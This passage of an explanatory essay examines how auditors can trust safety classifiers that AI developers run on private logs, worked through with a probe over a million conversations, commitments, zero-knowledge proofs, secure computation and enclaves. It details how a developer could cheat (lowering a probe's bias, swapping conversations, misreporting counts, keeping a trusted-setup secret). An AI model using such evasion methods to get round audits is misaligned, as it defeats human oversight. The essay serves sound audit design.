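# How an outside auditor can trust a safety classifier run on an AI developer's private data

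## What an auditor has to trust when the developer runs the test

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by people who do not work for that company. Financial auditors read a company's books, but AI auditors often cannot see the records that bear most directly on safety. These include the text a model was trained on, users' conversations with it, and its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Developers are reluctant to hand these records over because some are trade secrets and some are other people's private messages. One option is for the developer to keep the data and run a safety classifier on it, which is a program that gives each record a score or a label for some hazard, such as deception or help with weapons. The developer reports the result, and the auditor has to decide whether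 to believe it without anyone outside the company having seen the data.

The developer has a stake in the test result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the company that wants to ship quickly also judges whether its system is too risky to ship, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not see a company's internal audits as credible or independent.

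None of this shows that any particular developer would cheat, but an audit that works only on honest developers is little use to a sceptic, and current audits are mostly of that kind. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lowest, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the auditor gathers direct evidence over months but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. The group expected only these two levels to be practicable by mid-2026. The top level should hold up against a company with the money and motive to cheat, and they guessed that it would be practicable in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

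### What queries cannot reach

An auditor could avoid the private data by sending the model prompts and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. It distinguishes this from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of internals such as activations; white-box access, which opens the whole system, including the weights; and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and deployment details. One of the paper's objections to black-box testing is that there are far too many possible prompts, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the test prompts can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say more bluntly, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*,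 that most such testing amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because a system's answers show how it actually behaves, whatever its documentation claims. That seems right, but to find out how many of last month's users got help with a cyberattack, an auditor needs the developer's logs. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) report knowing of no model provider that had made its interaction logs widely available, even as privacy-preserving metadata. But according to OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the few outsiders who do get access often get too much, which exposes the owner to unnecessary privacy, security and intellectual-property risks.

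### One probe and a million conversations

A linear probe is a simple, very small safety classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind builds probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team runs labelled example prompts through the model, records the activations at one fixed layer near the middle, and fits the probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. The best probes in the paper, which are more complex than a linear probe, did better than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google now runs in its live service.

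In its linear form the probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z = w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the record.

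Suppose a developer has logged one million conversations and stored one activation vector of 4,096 numbers for each, averaged over the conversation's tokens (the word fragments a model works on). Averaging the vectors first gives the same result as running the plain linear probe on each token and averaging its results. The developer and auditor have agreed on one probe for cyberattack help. It flags conversations that score above 0.9, which happens when w·h + b exceeds about 2.2. A sum of 3 gives a score of 0.95 and a flag, while a sum of 1 gives 0.73 and no flag. Running the probe on every conversation takes about four billion multiplications, a small task for one ordinary computer. The developer reports 1,200 flags.

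### What has to be true for 1,200 to mean anything

Reuel and colleagues distinguish assessment, finding out what a system is like, from verification, checking a specific claim about it. The count involves several claims to verify, and any one of them can be false on its own. Suppose, for example, that an honest run of a good probe over the full logs would have produced 3,000 flags.

The auditor must first trust that the developer ran the agreed classifier, because nobody outside the company watched. If the developer lowers b by 1, every conversation with a sum between 2.2 and 3.2 drops below the threshold. That change alone might cut the number of flagged conversations from 3,000 to 1,200, and nothing about the remaining flags would look odd.

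The probe must also have run on the genuine and complete data. The developer could leave the probe untouched but replace 1,800 of the worst conversations with 1,800 requests for recipes, keeping the total at a million. Reuel and colleagues point out the same gap for training data, where showing that a dataset is clean proves little if the developer trained the model on a different one. More subtly, the developer could substitute nothing but fail to mention a second logging system that handles some of the conversations. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a LessWrong post, describes this as the difference between a positive commitment (the check ran on this data) and a negative one (nothing relevant is going on elsewhere), and warns that a checking pipeline gives only the positive kind by default.

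The crudest way to cheat is to run everything properly, get 3,000, and report 1,200. So the auditor needs some reason to think the reported output is what the classifier computed.

Last, the auditor has to trust that the classifier measures what its supplier claims and has no backdoor. A probe fitted only to crude examples may catch a user who asks for "malware" by name but miss one who presents the request as coursework. A result of 1,200 would then be wrong even though the agreed probe really produced it from the real data. This can happen without any dishonesty. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Someone can also cause wrong results deliberately by adding a backdoor. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains a backdoor as a modification that makes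 a system behave differently on a particular trigger input.

The developer, in turn, requires that the test reveal only the agreed output. This requirement can be strict. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving how a commercial language model produced its answers, protects the model's weights, activations, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, as well as its depth, width and number formats. It also requires that secrets not affect a proof's size, when it arrives, or whether the system produces one at all.

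An auditor can cheat too. A reader's comment under *Auditor in a box* describes a classifier that raises a false alarm if and only if the developer is using a certain training technique. The developer would win an appeal against the alarm, but the auditor would still have learned the developer's secret. In the running example, a count between zero and one million can carry just under 20 bits of information, while a list of which conversations the probe flagged could carry a million bits. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* therefore recommends yes-or-no questions, so that at most one bit leaves per run. Repeated runs can still leak more, and most auditors would like to know much more than a yes or no.

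### Who supplies the classifier

How hard each of these claims is to establish depends a good deal on where the probe came from.

If the auditor supplies the classifier, the auditor has little reason to worry that it hides something, but the developer has good reason to worry about running an outsider's program on its most sensitive data. The auditor also cannot build a probe alone, because a probe works on the activations of the model it was fitted to. Someone has to run the auditor's labelled examples through the developer's model and fit the probe's weights to the resulting activations. Unless they take precautions, the developer sees the examples and the auditor sees the activations. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) is about keeping each side's data secret from the other.

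If the developer supplies the classifier, all of that gets easier, because the probe may already be running in its live service, but it is harder to trust that the probe is any good. Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained from different random starting points vary a lot in quality, and they use this variation to select the best ones. A developer could run the same search but submit the probe that flags the fewest of its own logs while still scoring acceptably on a public test set. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the word "confirmation" for outside checks on a developer's own tests and "robustness" for checks in which the assessors bring their own methods. It concedes that fully replicating a developer's test may be infeasible where doing so would expose sensitive information or company secrets.

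A third party might supply the classifier instead. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* uses an openly available language model that both sides can inspect, with instructions that both sides sign. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) similarly describes a public safety filter with a private AI agent behind it. Using an open classifier addresses the suspicion that one side planted something only it knows about, but it also lets a developer practise on an identical copy until it finds inputs that the classifier misses. An apparently untried alternative, suggested by the reader who raised the false-alarm trick, is to take a majority vote of five closed classifiers from auditing firms in five countries, so that three firms would have to collude.

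### Fixing data without showing it

Several of the cheats above rely on changing something after the fact, which a hash function makes easy to detect. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the file gives an entirely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files that share a string. An auditor who holds the hash of the agreed probe and can later check it against the file that ran will see at once if b was lowered. But a hash doesn't describe the file it identifies. *Double Blind Evals* notes that unless outsiders can rebuild the program from its source and get the same hash, they learn that some fixed program is running, but not which one.

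A bare hash also fails to hide anything guessable. Suppose the developer wants to fix its count on Monday and reveal it on Friday. If it publishes the hash of "1200", the auditor can hash every number from zero to one million in about a second and see which one matches. So the developer first draws a long random string r and publishes the hash of r followed by 1200. The auditor can't work out the count from this hash, because there are far too many possible values of r to try. On Friday the developer sends over r and 1200, and the auditor hashes them together and checks that the result matches the published hash. To claim 900 instead, the developer would need another random string that gives the same hash with 900, and it has no feasible way to find one. The published hash is called a commitment, because it binds the developer to the data while keeping the data hidden.

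The same method covers the million activation vectors. The developer hashes each vector with its own random string, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single short string remains after 20 rounds. That string commits the developer to the whole collection. To open one conversation later, the developer reveals its vector, the vector's random string and 20 neighbouring hashes, while the other 999,999 vectors stay hidden.

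Often the developer does not need to open the commitment. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about how a company trained a language model, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then proves a statement about them without showing the auditor any weights. A commitment prevents the developer from changing the data later, but it cannot show that the data was genuine when committed. A developer could have swapped out the 1,800 conversations beforehand.

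### Three ways to earn the trust

People now propose three approaches to closing the rest of the gap, and Reuel and colleagues mention versions of all three. The approaches differ mainly in what the auditor has to rely on. The first is cryptographic proof. The developer commits to the data and the probe, runs the probe, and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on hidden data was done correctly and reveals nothing else except the agreed output. The auditor relies on mathematics, and the developer has to do extra computation to produce the proof.

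In the second approach, the developer runs the probe inside an enclave, a region of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hardware signs a report of which code it loaded. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that the developer cannot break into the enclave, even with physical access to the machine.

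The third idea relies on people and on control of the premises. Inspectors work on site, perhaps as evaluators embedded in the company. Either the test runs on machines that both sides have examined and both guard, or the inspectors repeat a sample of the computations to check that the results match. This is the oldest of the three ideas and the only one that puts someone in a position to ask about the second logging system.

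## The case for cryptographic proof

The developer can run the probe on hardware nobody else has seen, then send the auditor the count of 1,200 flags with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. If the count is false, the proof will almost certainly fail the auditor's check. The auditor therefore does not need to trust the developer's staff to run the probe honestly, a chip manufacturer to build a secure processor, or an inspector to watch the right machine.

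Solberg (2026) compares cryptographic proof with other kinds of evidence in *Sable*, a paper from the company MoonMath.ai about proving what a language model computed. Only a cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it at any later time without the model's weights. A regulator, a court and a foreign government could each check the same file independently. The alternatives require more trust in people and equipment. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, doubt that the two sides can usually find a neutral third party, because that party would have to see the trade secrets, understand the training in depth and keep what it saw secure. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, point out that one bug in an enclave's low-level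 code can break both secrecy and correctness.

### What the proof promises

In the running example, the developer is the prover, the auditor is the verifier, and the statement is "the committed probe flags exactly 1,200 of the million committed activation vectors". *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the standard requirements for a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement, so a developer whose count is 1,200 can always produce a file that passes. Soundness means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement, so a developer whose count is 3,000 can't produce a passing file that claims 1,200. Zero knowledge is the secrecy already described, which means that the auditor learns the number 1,200 but not which conversations the probe flagged.

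Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if someone who knew only the statement being proved, and none of the data, could write an exchange that looks just like the real one. The real exchange then cannot have taught the auditor anything about the data beyond that statement.

Soundness always leaves a small chance of error. *zkLLMPoT* bounds the chance that a prover with realistic computing power can cheat successfully at about 1 in 2^127. Balan and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, a scheme that assumes limited computing power is an "argument", and that "proof" should mean soundness against unlimited computing power. Nearly all practical systems are arguments, but most people call them proofs.

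Zero knowledge does not prevent leaks through the agreed output. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that "print the training data" is a computation like any other. A developer therefore has to protect itself by refusing such a request.

### How the auditor catches a false sum

It may seem odd that a file can vouch for billions of multiplications that the auditor never repeats. A tiny probe shows how. Let its two weights be 2 and 3, and let the two activations be 5 and 1, so that w·h = 2×5 + 3×1 = 13. Draw a straight line through each pair. The line w(X) = 2 + X gives 2 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1, and the line h(X) = 5 − 4X gives 5 and 1. Their product is

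g(X) = (2 + X)(5 − 4X) = 10 − 3X − 4X²

and the dot product is g(0) + g(1) = 10 + 3 = 13.

Now suppose the developer claims 12. It has to send the auditor a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 10 − 4X − 4X². The auditor picks a random number, say 7, and asks for w(7) and h(7), which are 9 and −23. Their product is −207, but the false formula gives −214 at 7, so the auditor rejects the claim. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes only if the auditor happens to pick one of those. *zkLLMPoT* works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2^255, which gives the auditor about 2^255 numbers to choose from.

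This method is the sumcheck protocol. Each round halves the number of terms, so a probe with 4,096 weights takes 12 rounds, and a false claim has at most 24 chances in 2^255 of passing all of them. At the end, the auditor needs one value from the weights and one from the activations instead of all 8,192 numbers. The developer supplies those values using a polynomial commitment, which fixes a formula in advance, like the commitments described earlier, but also lets the developer prove the formula's value at a single point. The auditor doesn't have to be present to pick the random numbers. The developer can take them from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which it cannot usefully control, and the whole exchange becomes one file.

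Even single values such as w(7) reveal a little information. Solberg's system sends them openly, and he calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends the system, as built, for models whose weights are already public. *zkLLMPoT* adds random numbers to its commitments and to the formula sent in each round, so that what the auditor sees reveals nothing about the hidden values.

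This scheme directly supports only addition and multiplication. To prove that a record crosses the probe's threshold, the developer can scale the numbers up to integers, subtract the threshold from the record's sum, and show that the result appears in a table of non-negative numbers. For curves such as the sigmoid, the developer can use a table of matching inputs and outputs.

Arithmetic with remainders creates a new way to cheat. If the prime were 101, sums of 103 and 2 would look identical, and a record that deserved a flag could pass as harmless. Solberg uses a prime near 2^31 because small numbers make proving fast, but some sums inside a language model come close to that size, so much of his paper is devoted to showing that none can wrap around. A mistake in that kind of reasoning would let false proofs through. The auditor therefore still has to trust the people who turned the computation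 into equations and wrote the checking program. The method isn't quite "trustless", but this is much better than trusting the developer, because outsiders can read the program and write their own version of it.

### ZkAudit, from committed data to a proved audit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit to cover a model's training as well as the test that an auditor later runs. It works in five steps:

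1. The developer commits to every training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which training uses the examples. This prevents the developer from picking an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The developer trains the model. For each batch of examples it proves that it computed the model's output, the error and the resulting change to the weights as the declared method requires.
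4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends an audit function, which can be any computation on the data and the weights. The developer runs it and publishes the output with a further proof, which also ties the weights to the ones committed in step 4.

The auditor learns the model's architecture but neither its weights nor its data.

The team tried this on MobileNet v2, a family of small image classifiers, using photographs of flowers, cars and skin diseases, and on a small film recommender with 900,188 ratings. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on how precise the arithmetic was. Proving a step for the recommender took between about 3 and 24 seconds per example. Checking a 9-kilobyte image proof took around 10 milliseconds. The image classifiers lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared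 with ordinary training.

| Audit | What it asks | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank an item lower than a user would expect? | Film ratings | $0.42 for an answer within 5%, $10.59 within 1% |
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble a rights-holder's image? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would the recommendations change if the training inputs changed? | Film ratings | $8,456, because the model has to be trained twice |

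The costs are for rented cloud computers. For whole training runs they are estimates, because the team carried out the training but extrapolated the cost of proving it. The paper compares the $8,456 with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American company. This comparison favors the method, because the first figure covers a film recommender and the second covers an entire corporation.

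ZkAudit does not stop a developer from putting manipulated examples into the committed dataset. Its designers acknowledge this and say a full audit would also need proofs that the data was valid and that the developer prepared it correctly. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet linked such proofs into a single chain from raw data to a model's answers.

### Proving the probe and proving the activations

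A linear probe is a logistic regression, a very small statistical model. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs for a logistic regression with 108 inputs. Proving one prediction took 0.41 seconds with one proof tool and 0.61 seconds with another, and checking the proof took roughly a third of a second or less. Computing the prediction without a proof took under five millionths of a second, so proving it took roughly 100,000 times as long. At 0.6 seconds each, a million proofs made one after another would take one machine about a week.

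The developer can, however, cover the whole batch of 4.1 billion multiplications with one proof instead of a million, so the fixed overhead of starting a proof arises only once. Committing to the activation vectors would probably take longer than the arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* needed 124 to 142 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to commit to a billion numbers. At that rate, 4.1 billion would take about nine minutes, so proving the probe takes little compute.

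That proof assures the auditor that the developer did not lower b or turn 3,000 into 1,200. But the developer supplied the vectors, and nothing yet ties them to the model or to any conversation. The developer could have altered 1,800 of them before committing. To rule this out, the developer would also have to commit to the conversations and the model's weights, and prove that running the model on each conversation produces its vector. The proof must then cover the model's own computation, the forward pass.

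Suppose the model has 8 billion weights and uses each once per token, which takes about 8 billion multiplications. The probe reads a layer near the middle, so the proof has to cover only the first half of the model, or 4 billion weights. If conversations average 1,000 tokens, a million of them contain a billion tokens.

Probe: 1,000,000 × 4,096 ≈ 4.1 × 10⁹ multiplications

Forward pass: 1,000,000,000 × 4,000,000,000 = 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications

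The model's side is about a billion times larger. The count also leaves out the steps least suited to proofs, such as softmax, the operation that turns a model's comparisons between tokens into proportions. In the benchmarks of *zkLLMPoT*, softmax took 56% to 64% of proving time.

Even a complete proof of the forward pass would cover only the model the company committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that their own proofs apply to the committed files, not to whatever program is serving the company's customers.

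### The secret behind a trusted setup

Both tools in the logistic-regression test, and ZkAudit in its main form, depend on public parameters that someone must first generate. The danger is that someone knows the secret number, s, used to generate them. In the KZG scheme, which ZkAudit uses, the parameters are the powers s, s², s³ and so on, each disguised in a way that people can calculate with but cannot undo. A commitment to a formula g is the disguised form of the number g(s). As long as nobody knows s, nobody can find a second formula with the same value at s.

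Suppose a forger kept the secret s, and s is 7. The original formula from the small example, 10 − 3X − 4X², equals −207 at 7, and so does X − 214. The two formulas therefore have the same commitment, and the forger can commit to one and later open the other. With a little more work, a developer who kept s could prove a count of 1,200 for a probe that flagged 3,000, and the proof would pass the auditor's check. The auditor can trust the proof only if s has been destroyed. Cryptographers call s "toxic waste", as Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) explain in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

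A ceremony spreads this risk over many people. The first contributor picks a secret number and publishes the disguised powers. Each later contributor picks another number and multiplies it into the list without learning the earlier ones. The final s is the product of all the contributions. If these were 5, 8 and 11, then s would be 440. Someone who knew the 5 and the 8 would know only that s is a multiple of 40. The ceremony works with remainders modulo a prime, where every number is a multiple of 40, so this doesn't narrow down s. If one contributor deletes their number, the others can't recover s even if they all conspire. ZkAudit can use parameters from a public ceremony that had over 75 contributors when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wrote. If a ceremony is still open, a suspicious auditor can contribute a number and delete it, and then doesn't need to trust the other contributors.

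A setup that one party runs alone doesn't protect against forged proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen layers of language models with up to 70 billion weights, used test parameters generated on the experimenters' own machines. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but a developer that did the same in a real audit could forge any proof.

Some proof systems do not need the secret at all. ZkAudit can run on inner-product arguments, which need no trusted setup but produce larger proofs. STARKs and Solberg's system avoid the setup by relying on hash functions. Researchers also expect hash-based proofs to hold up better against future quantum computers, but these proofs are larger too. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, although it covers a far bigger computation than ZkAudit's 9-kilobyte proofs. Size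 matters a great deal to the cryptocurrency projects that funded much of this research, because thousands of computers may have to store every proof. It matters little to an auditor who downloads a few files a year, so a trusted setup looks like an avoidable risk for AI audits.

### When the auditor has a secret too

Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof must see every input to the computation, so a developer who produces one sees the probe. If the auditor wants to hide the probe from the developer and the developer wants to hide its data from the auditor, they need secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

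Suppose the auditor's probe has the single weight 3 and the developer's activation is 5. They want the product, 15, without exchanging those numbers. In a preparatory stage the auditor receives a random number, 10, and the developer receives another, 4. The two also receive random-looking pieces of 10 × 4 = 40, say 27 for the auditor and 13 for the developer. The auditor now sends 3 − 10 = −7, and the developer sends 5 − 4 = 1. Neither message gives anything away, because the recipient does not know the random number inside it. The rest follows from an identity:

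3 × 5 = (−7 × 1) + (−7 × 4) + (10 × 1) + 40

The auditor works out −7 × 1 and 10 × 1, adds both to its piece, 27, and gets 30. The developer works out −7 × 4, adds that to its piece, 13, and gets −15. The two results add up to 15, though neither means anything on its own.

For the full probe, the auditor masks its 4,096 weights once and the developer masks all 4.1 billion activation numbers. At eight bytes per number, the developer sends about 33 gigabytes. Preparing the random numbers and comparing hidden scores with a threshold add to this, but the job remains feasible. Whole neural networks are much harder. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic for one image in a mid-sized network, and 22 seconds for one token from a 7-billion-weight language model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an image network of only eight layers might need 5 petabytes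 of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

Many of the faster protocols also assume that participants follow the instructions, even if they try to learn each other's private data. An auditor who suspects the developer of cheating cannot assume that. Other protocols withstand active cheating, and the 5-petabyte estimate is for one of them. But they guarantee only that the computation is correct for the inputs the developer supplies, which could be invented activations. Both sides must also be online at the same time, and the protocol produces nothing that a third party could check later. Secure computation seems best suited to running the probe, which is the small final step, with proofs or some other method used to verify the activations.

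### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs for language models have recently become much faster to generate. The timings below come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | Model | Workload | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as timed in *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion weights | One full run | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes |
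| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 megabytes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Not given |
| Sable, from Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 megabytes |
| FlashProve, as described by Solberg | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | Windows of 1,024 tokens | 111 tokens per second | 19 megabytes |

The zkLLM timing is from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method is much faster but checks only a path of neurons through the network. All the other systems in the table used a single GPU. Ordinary processors are slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens per minute on them for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

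*zkLLMPoT* lets a developer prove how a model scores on test texts chosen by an auditor. Despite having "proof of training" in its name, it does not prove how the model was trained. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's error on a set of refusals, and a range of acceptable values. The auditor picks the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, and the developer then proves what the committed model scores on them. This order keeps the developer from tuning the model to the texts or forging a dataset on which a certified model looks good. Both sides see the test texts, so the published scheme does not cover private conversations. Its timings also need some caution because they add up separate measurements of each operation, made on artificial numbers, rather than timing one complete proof.

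Solberg timed complete proofs covering all 64 layers of the model. Each took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof, and a request of 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents. A company reported these figures for its own product, but the code is public. FlashProve comes from the AI company Anthropic and, unlike Sable, hides the model's weights.

At FlashProve's speed, the billion tokens in the running example would occupy one GPU for about 104 days, or about a hundred GPUs for a day. A large developer could easily afford that. Somebody would still have to add the probe to the system, and real conversations may be longer than 1,024 tokens, but proving the activations behind a million conversations is no longer hopelessly expensive. In August 2026, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, called proof systems for language models early-stage infrastructure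 and not a replacement for ordinary high-volume serving. That still seems fair for a whole service, because proving every answer at Solberg's ratio would take more than 40 times the computing power that produced the answers.

Sampling brings the bill down. The developer commits to all million conversations and their vectors, and then the auditor names 2,500 at random for full proofs. If the developer had altered 1,800 of the vectors, the chance of catching at least one would be

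1 − (1 − 0.0018)^2500 ≈ 98.9%

and FlashProve's speed would put the proving time at a little over six hours on one GPU. A sample this small could easily miss a handful of altered vectors, and those might be the conversations that matter most.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, and Solberg notes that their results can change with the software, the number of requests processed together and even the order of additions. An exact proof needs exact arithmetic, so his proof covers an integer version of the model. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of the 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, he reports that the integer versions' benchmark scores were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals', so they perform about as well despite being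 slightly different models. But last month's users talked to the floating-point model, so a proof about the integer version could put conversations near the probe's threshold on the wrong side of it, and the count might come out as 1,170 or 1,240 without any cheating. The developer can avoid this by serving the integer version to its users, but that is a lot to ask for the sake of an audit.

Proving training remains impractical at any scale that matters for advanced AI. The largest network among the training proofs that *zkLLMPoT* lists for comparison has 10.1 million weights, while the model FlashProve handles has about 40,000 times as many. Kaizen, the system used for that network, took nearly 15 minutes to prove each training step, so a million steps would take 28 machine-years. Another system needed 100 hours to prove that a classifier with 41,000 weights had met a privacy standard in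 training. Training also needs more precise arithmetic than running a finished model, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found, and greater precision takes more computation to prove. Even if the overhead fell to Solberg's 41 to 50 times, proving a training run that used $100 million of computing would cost another $4 billion or more. Enclaves add far less overhead. In the measurements that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, image networks inside them took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as usual.

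## The case for attested hardware

An enclave adds little overhead because the developer runs the usual model in the usual floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has to turn the computation into equations or convert the model to integers first. The chip signs a statement of which program the enclave loaded, and the auditor gets this statement instead of a proof.

Enclaves also hide more than zero-knowledge proofs do, because whoever makes a proof has to see the auditor's probe. Secure multi-party computation keeps both the probe and the data secret, but it is still very slow for whole neural networks. An enclave can hold a full language model, the developer's logs and the auditor's secret probe at once, without either side seeing what the other put in. Enclaves are already in commercial use. In Private AI Compute, which Google built to protect its users' data, programs on separate machines check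 each other's attestations before they connect, and a program that fails gets no credentials.

### What the chip does

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out the basic properties of an enclave. An enclave today is often a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on part of a larger one. Normally, whoever administers the larger machine can read and alter everything inside the virtual one. For an enclave, the processor blocks this access, even for the larger machine's operating system, and disables the debugging tools that would let someone pause the program or watch it run.

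An administrator could also try to read the memory chips directly, so the processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps there. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A stolen copy of the memory is then unreadable.

Isolation and encryption protect the data, but they do not show the auditor which program is handling it. For that, the machine measures its software, which means that it hashes each layer as it loads. Starting from a fixed value m₀, it computes

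m₁ = H(m₀, firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)

m₃ = H(m₂, audit program)

where H is a hash function. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. A rigged operating system could give a false hash for the audit program, but its own hash is already part of m₂ by then, and it has no feasible way to bring m₃ back to the value the auditor expects.

The chip then signs a report of the measurements, called an attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. Only the chip can sign with that key, but anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these public keys, so the auditor can tell a genuine chip from a simulated one.

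Two additions make the attestation report hard to misuse. First, the auditor sends a random number that the chip must include in the report, which prevents the developer from reusing an old one. Second, the enclave generates a pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The auditor encrypts the probe with that key so that only that enclave can read it. The developer therefore can't show the report of a clean enclave and then divert the probe to another machine.

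Both sides keep their data encrypted until they have checked the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that releases a decryption key only when the request comes from an enclave with the right measurements. The developer can store its encrypted logs on the machine from the start, and only the agreed program can decrypt them.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins. Its attestation would be valid, but an administrator could log in afterwards and change the code. The enclave's operating system therefore has to leave out remote login, and its programs must be unable to send out any data except the agreed result. Both sides need to be able to read this software and rebuild it from source. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough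 to expose a substituted version, so not every auditor has to rebuild the software.

The processor's lowest-level code is an exception, since manufacturers do not publish it. The paper accepts this because the auditor already has to trust the manufacturer's signature, and every customer gets the same code, so the machine's operator can't use a special version against one victim. The auditor is left with two fairly narrow assumptions: that the manufacturer will not conspire with whoever runs the machine, and that nobody can break the chip's protections. The second is harder to believe when the developer owns the hardware.

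### A million conversations in an enclave

Suppose the auditor in the running example has its own probe and wants to keep it secret. The test could go like this:

1. The two sides write a short program together. It runs the developer's model on each conversation as far as the middle layer, averages the activations, applies the probe and counts the scores above 0.9. The count is its only output. Each side builds the program from source and notes the measurement it should produce.
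2. The developer starts an enclave with this program in it.
3. The auditor sends a random number and gets back an attestation. It checks the signature, the random number and the measurement. The developer does the same.
4. The developer's key service releases the keys to the conversations and the model's weights. The auditor encrypts the probe's 4,096 weights and its constant b with the enclave's public key and sends them in.
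5. The enclave runs the program and issues a second attestation, which ties the count to the hashes of the model, the conversations and the probe.
6. The enclave shuts down, and the processor destroys the memory key.

The developer can't lower b, because it has never seen b and can't write to the enclave's memory. If the program counts 3,000 flags and the developer reports 1,200, the signature won't match the reported count. The developer could still replace 1,800 conversations before encrypting them, just as it could before committing to them.

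Proofs require so much computation because they have to tie the activations to the model. The enclave does this by running the model itself, so the vectors must come from the model and conversations whose hashes appear in the attestation, and nobody has to prove 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications. The enclave can also use the same floating-point model that the users talked to, so the count should not change to 1,170 or 1,240 because of a conversion to integers, though small rounding differences could remain.

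An enclave also makes the probe easier to fit. The agreed program could run the auditor's labelled examples through the model, fit the probe and apply it straight away, without showing the examples to the developer or the activations to the auditor.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a full three-stage protocol and built a prototype. Their auditor tests a model with prepared questions instead of searching logs, but the system is otherwise much the same.

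The first is optional and is for models too big for the enclave that will run the audit. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, which quantises it, storing each weight with fewer digits. The enclave then publishes an attestation linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller one.

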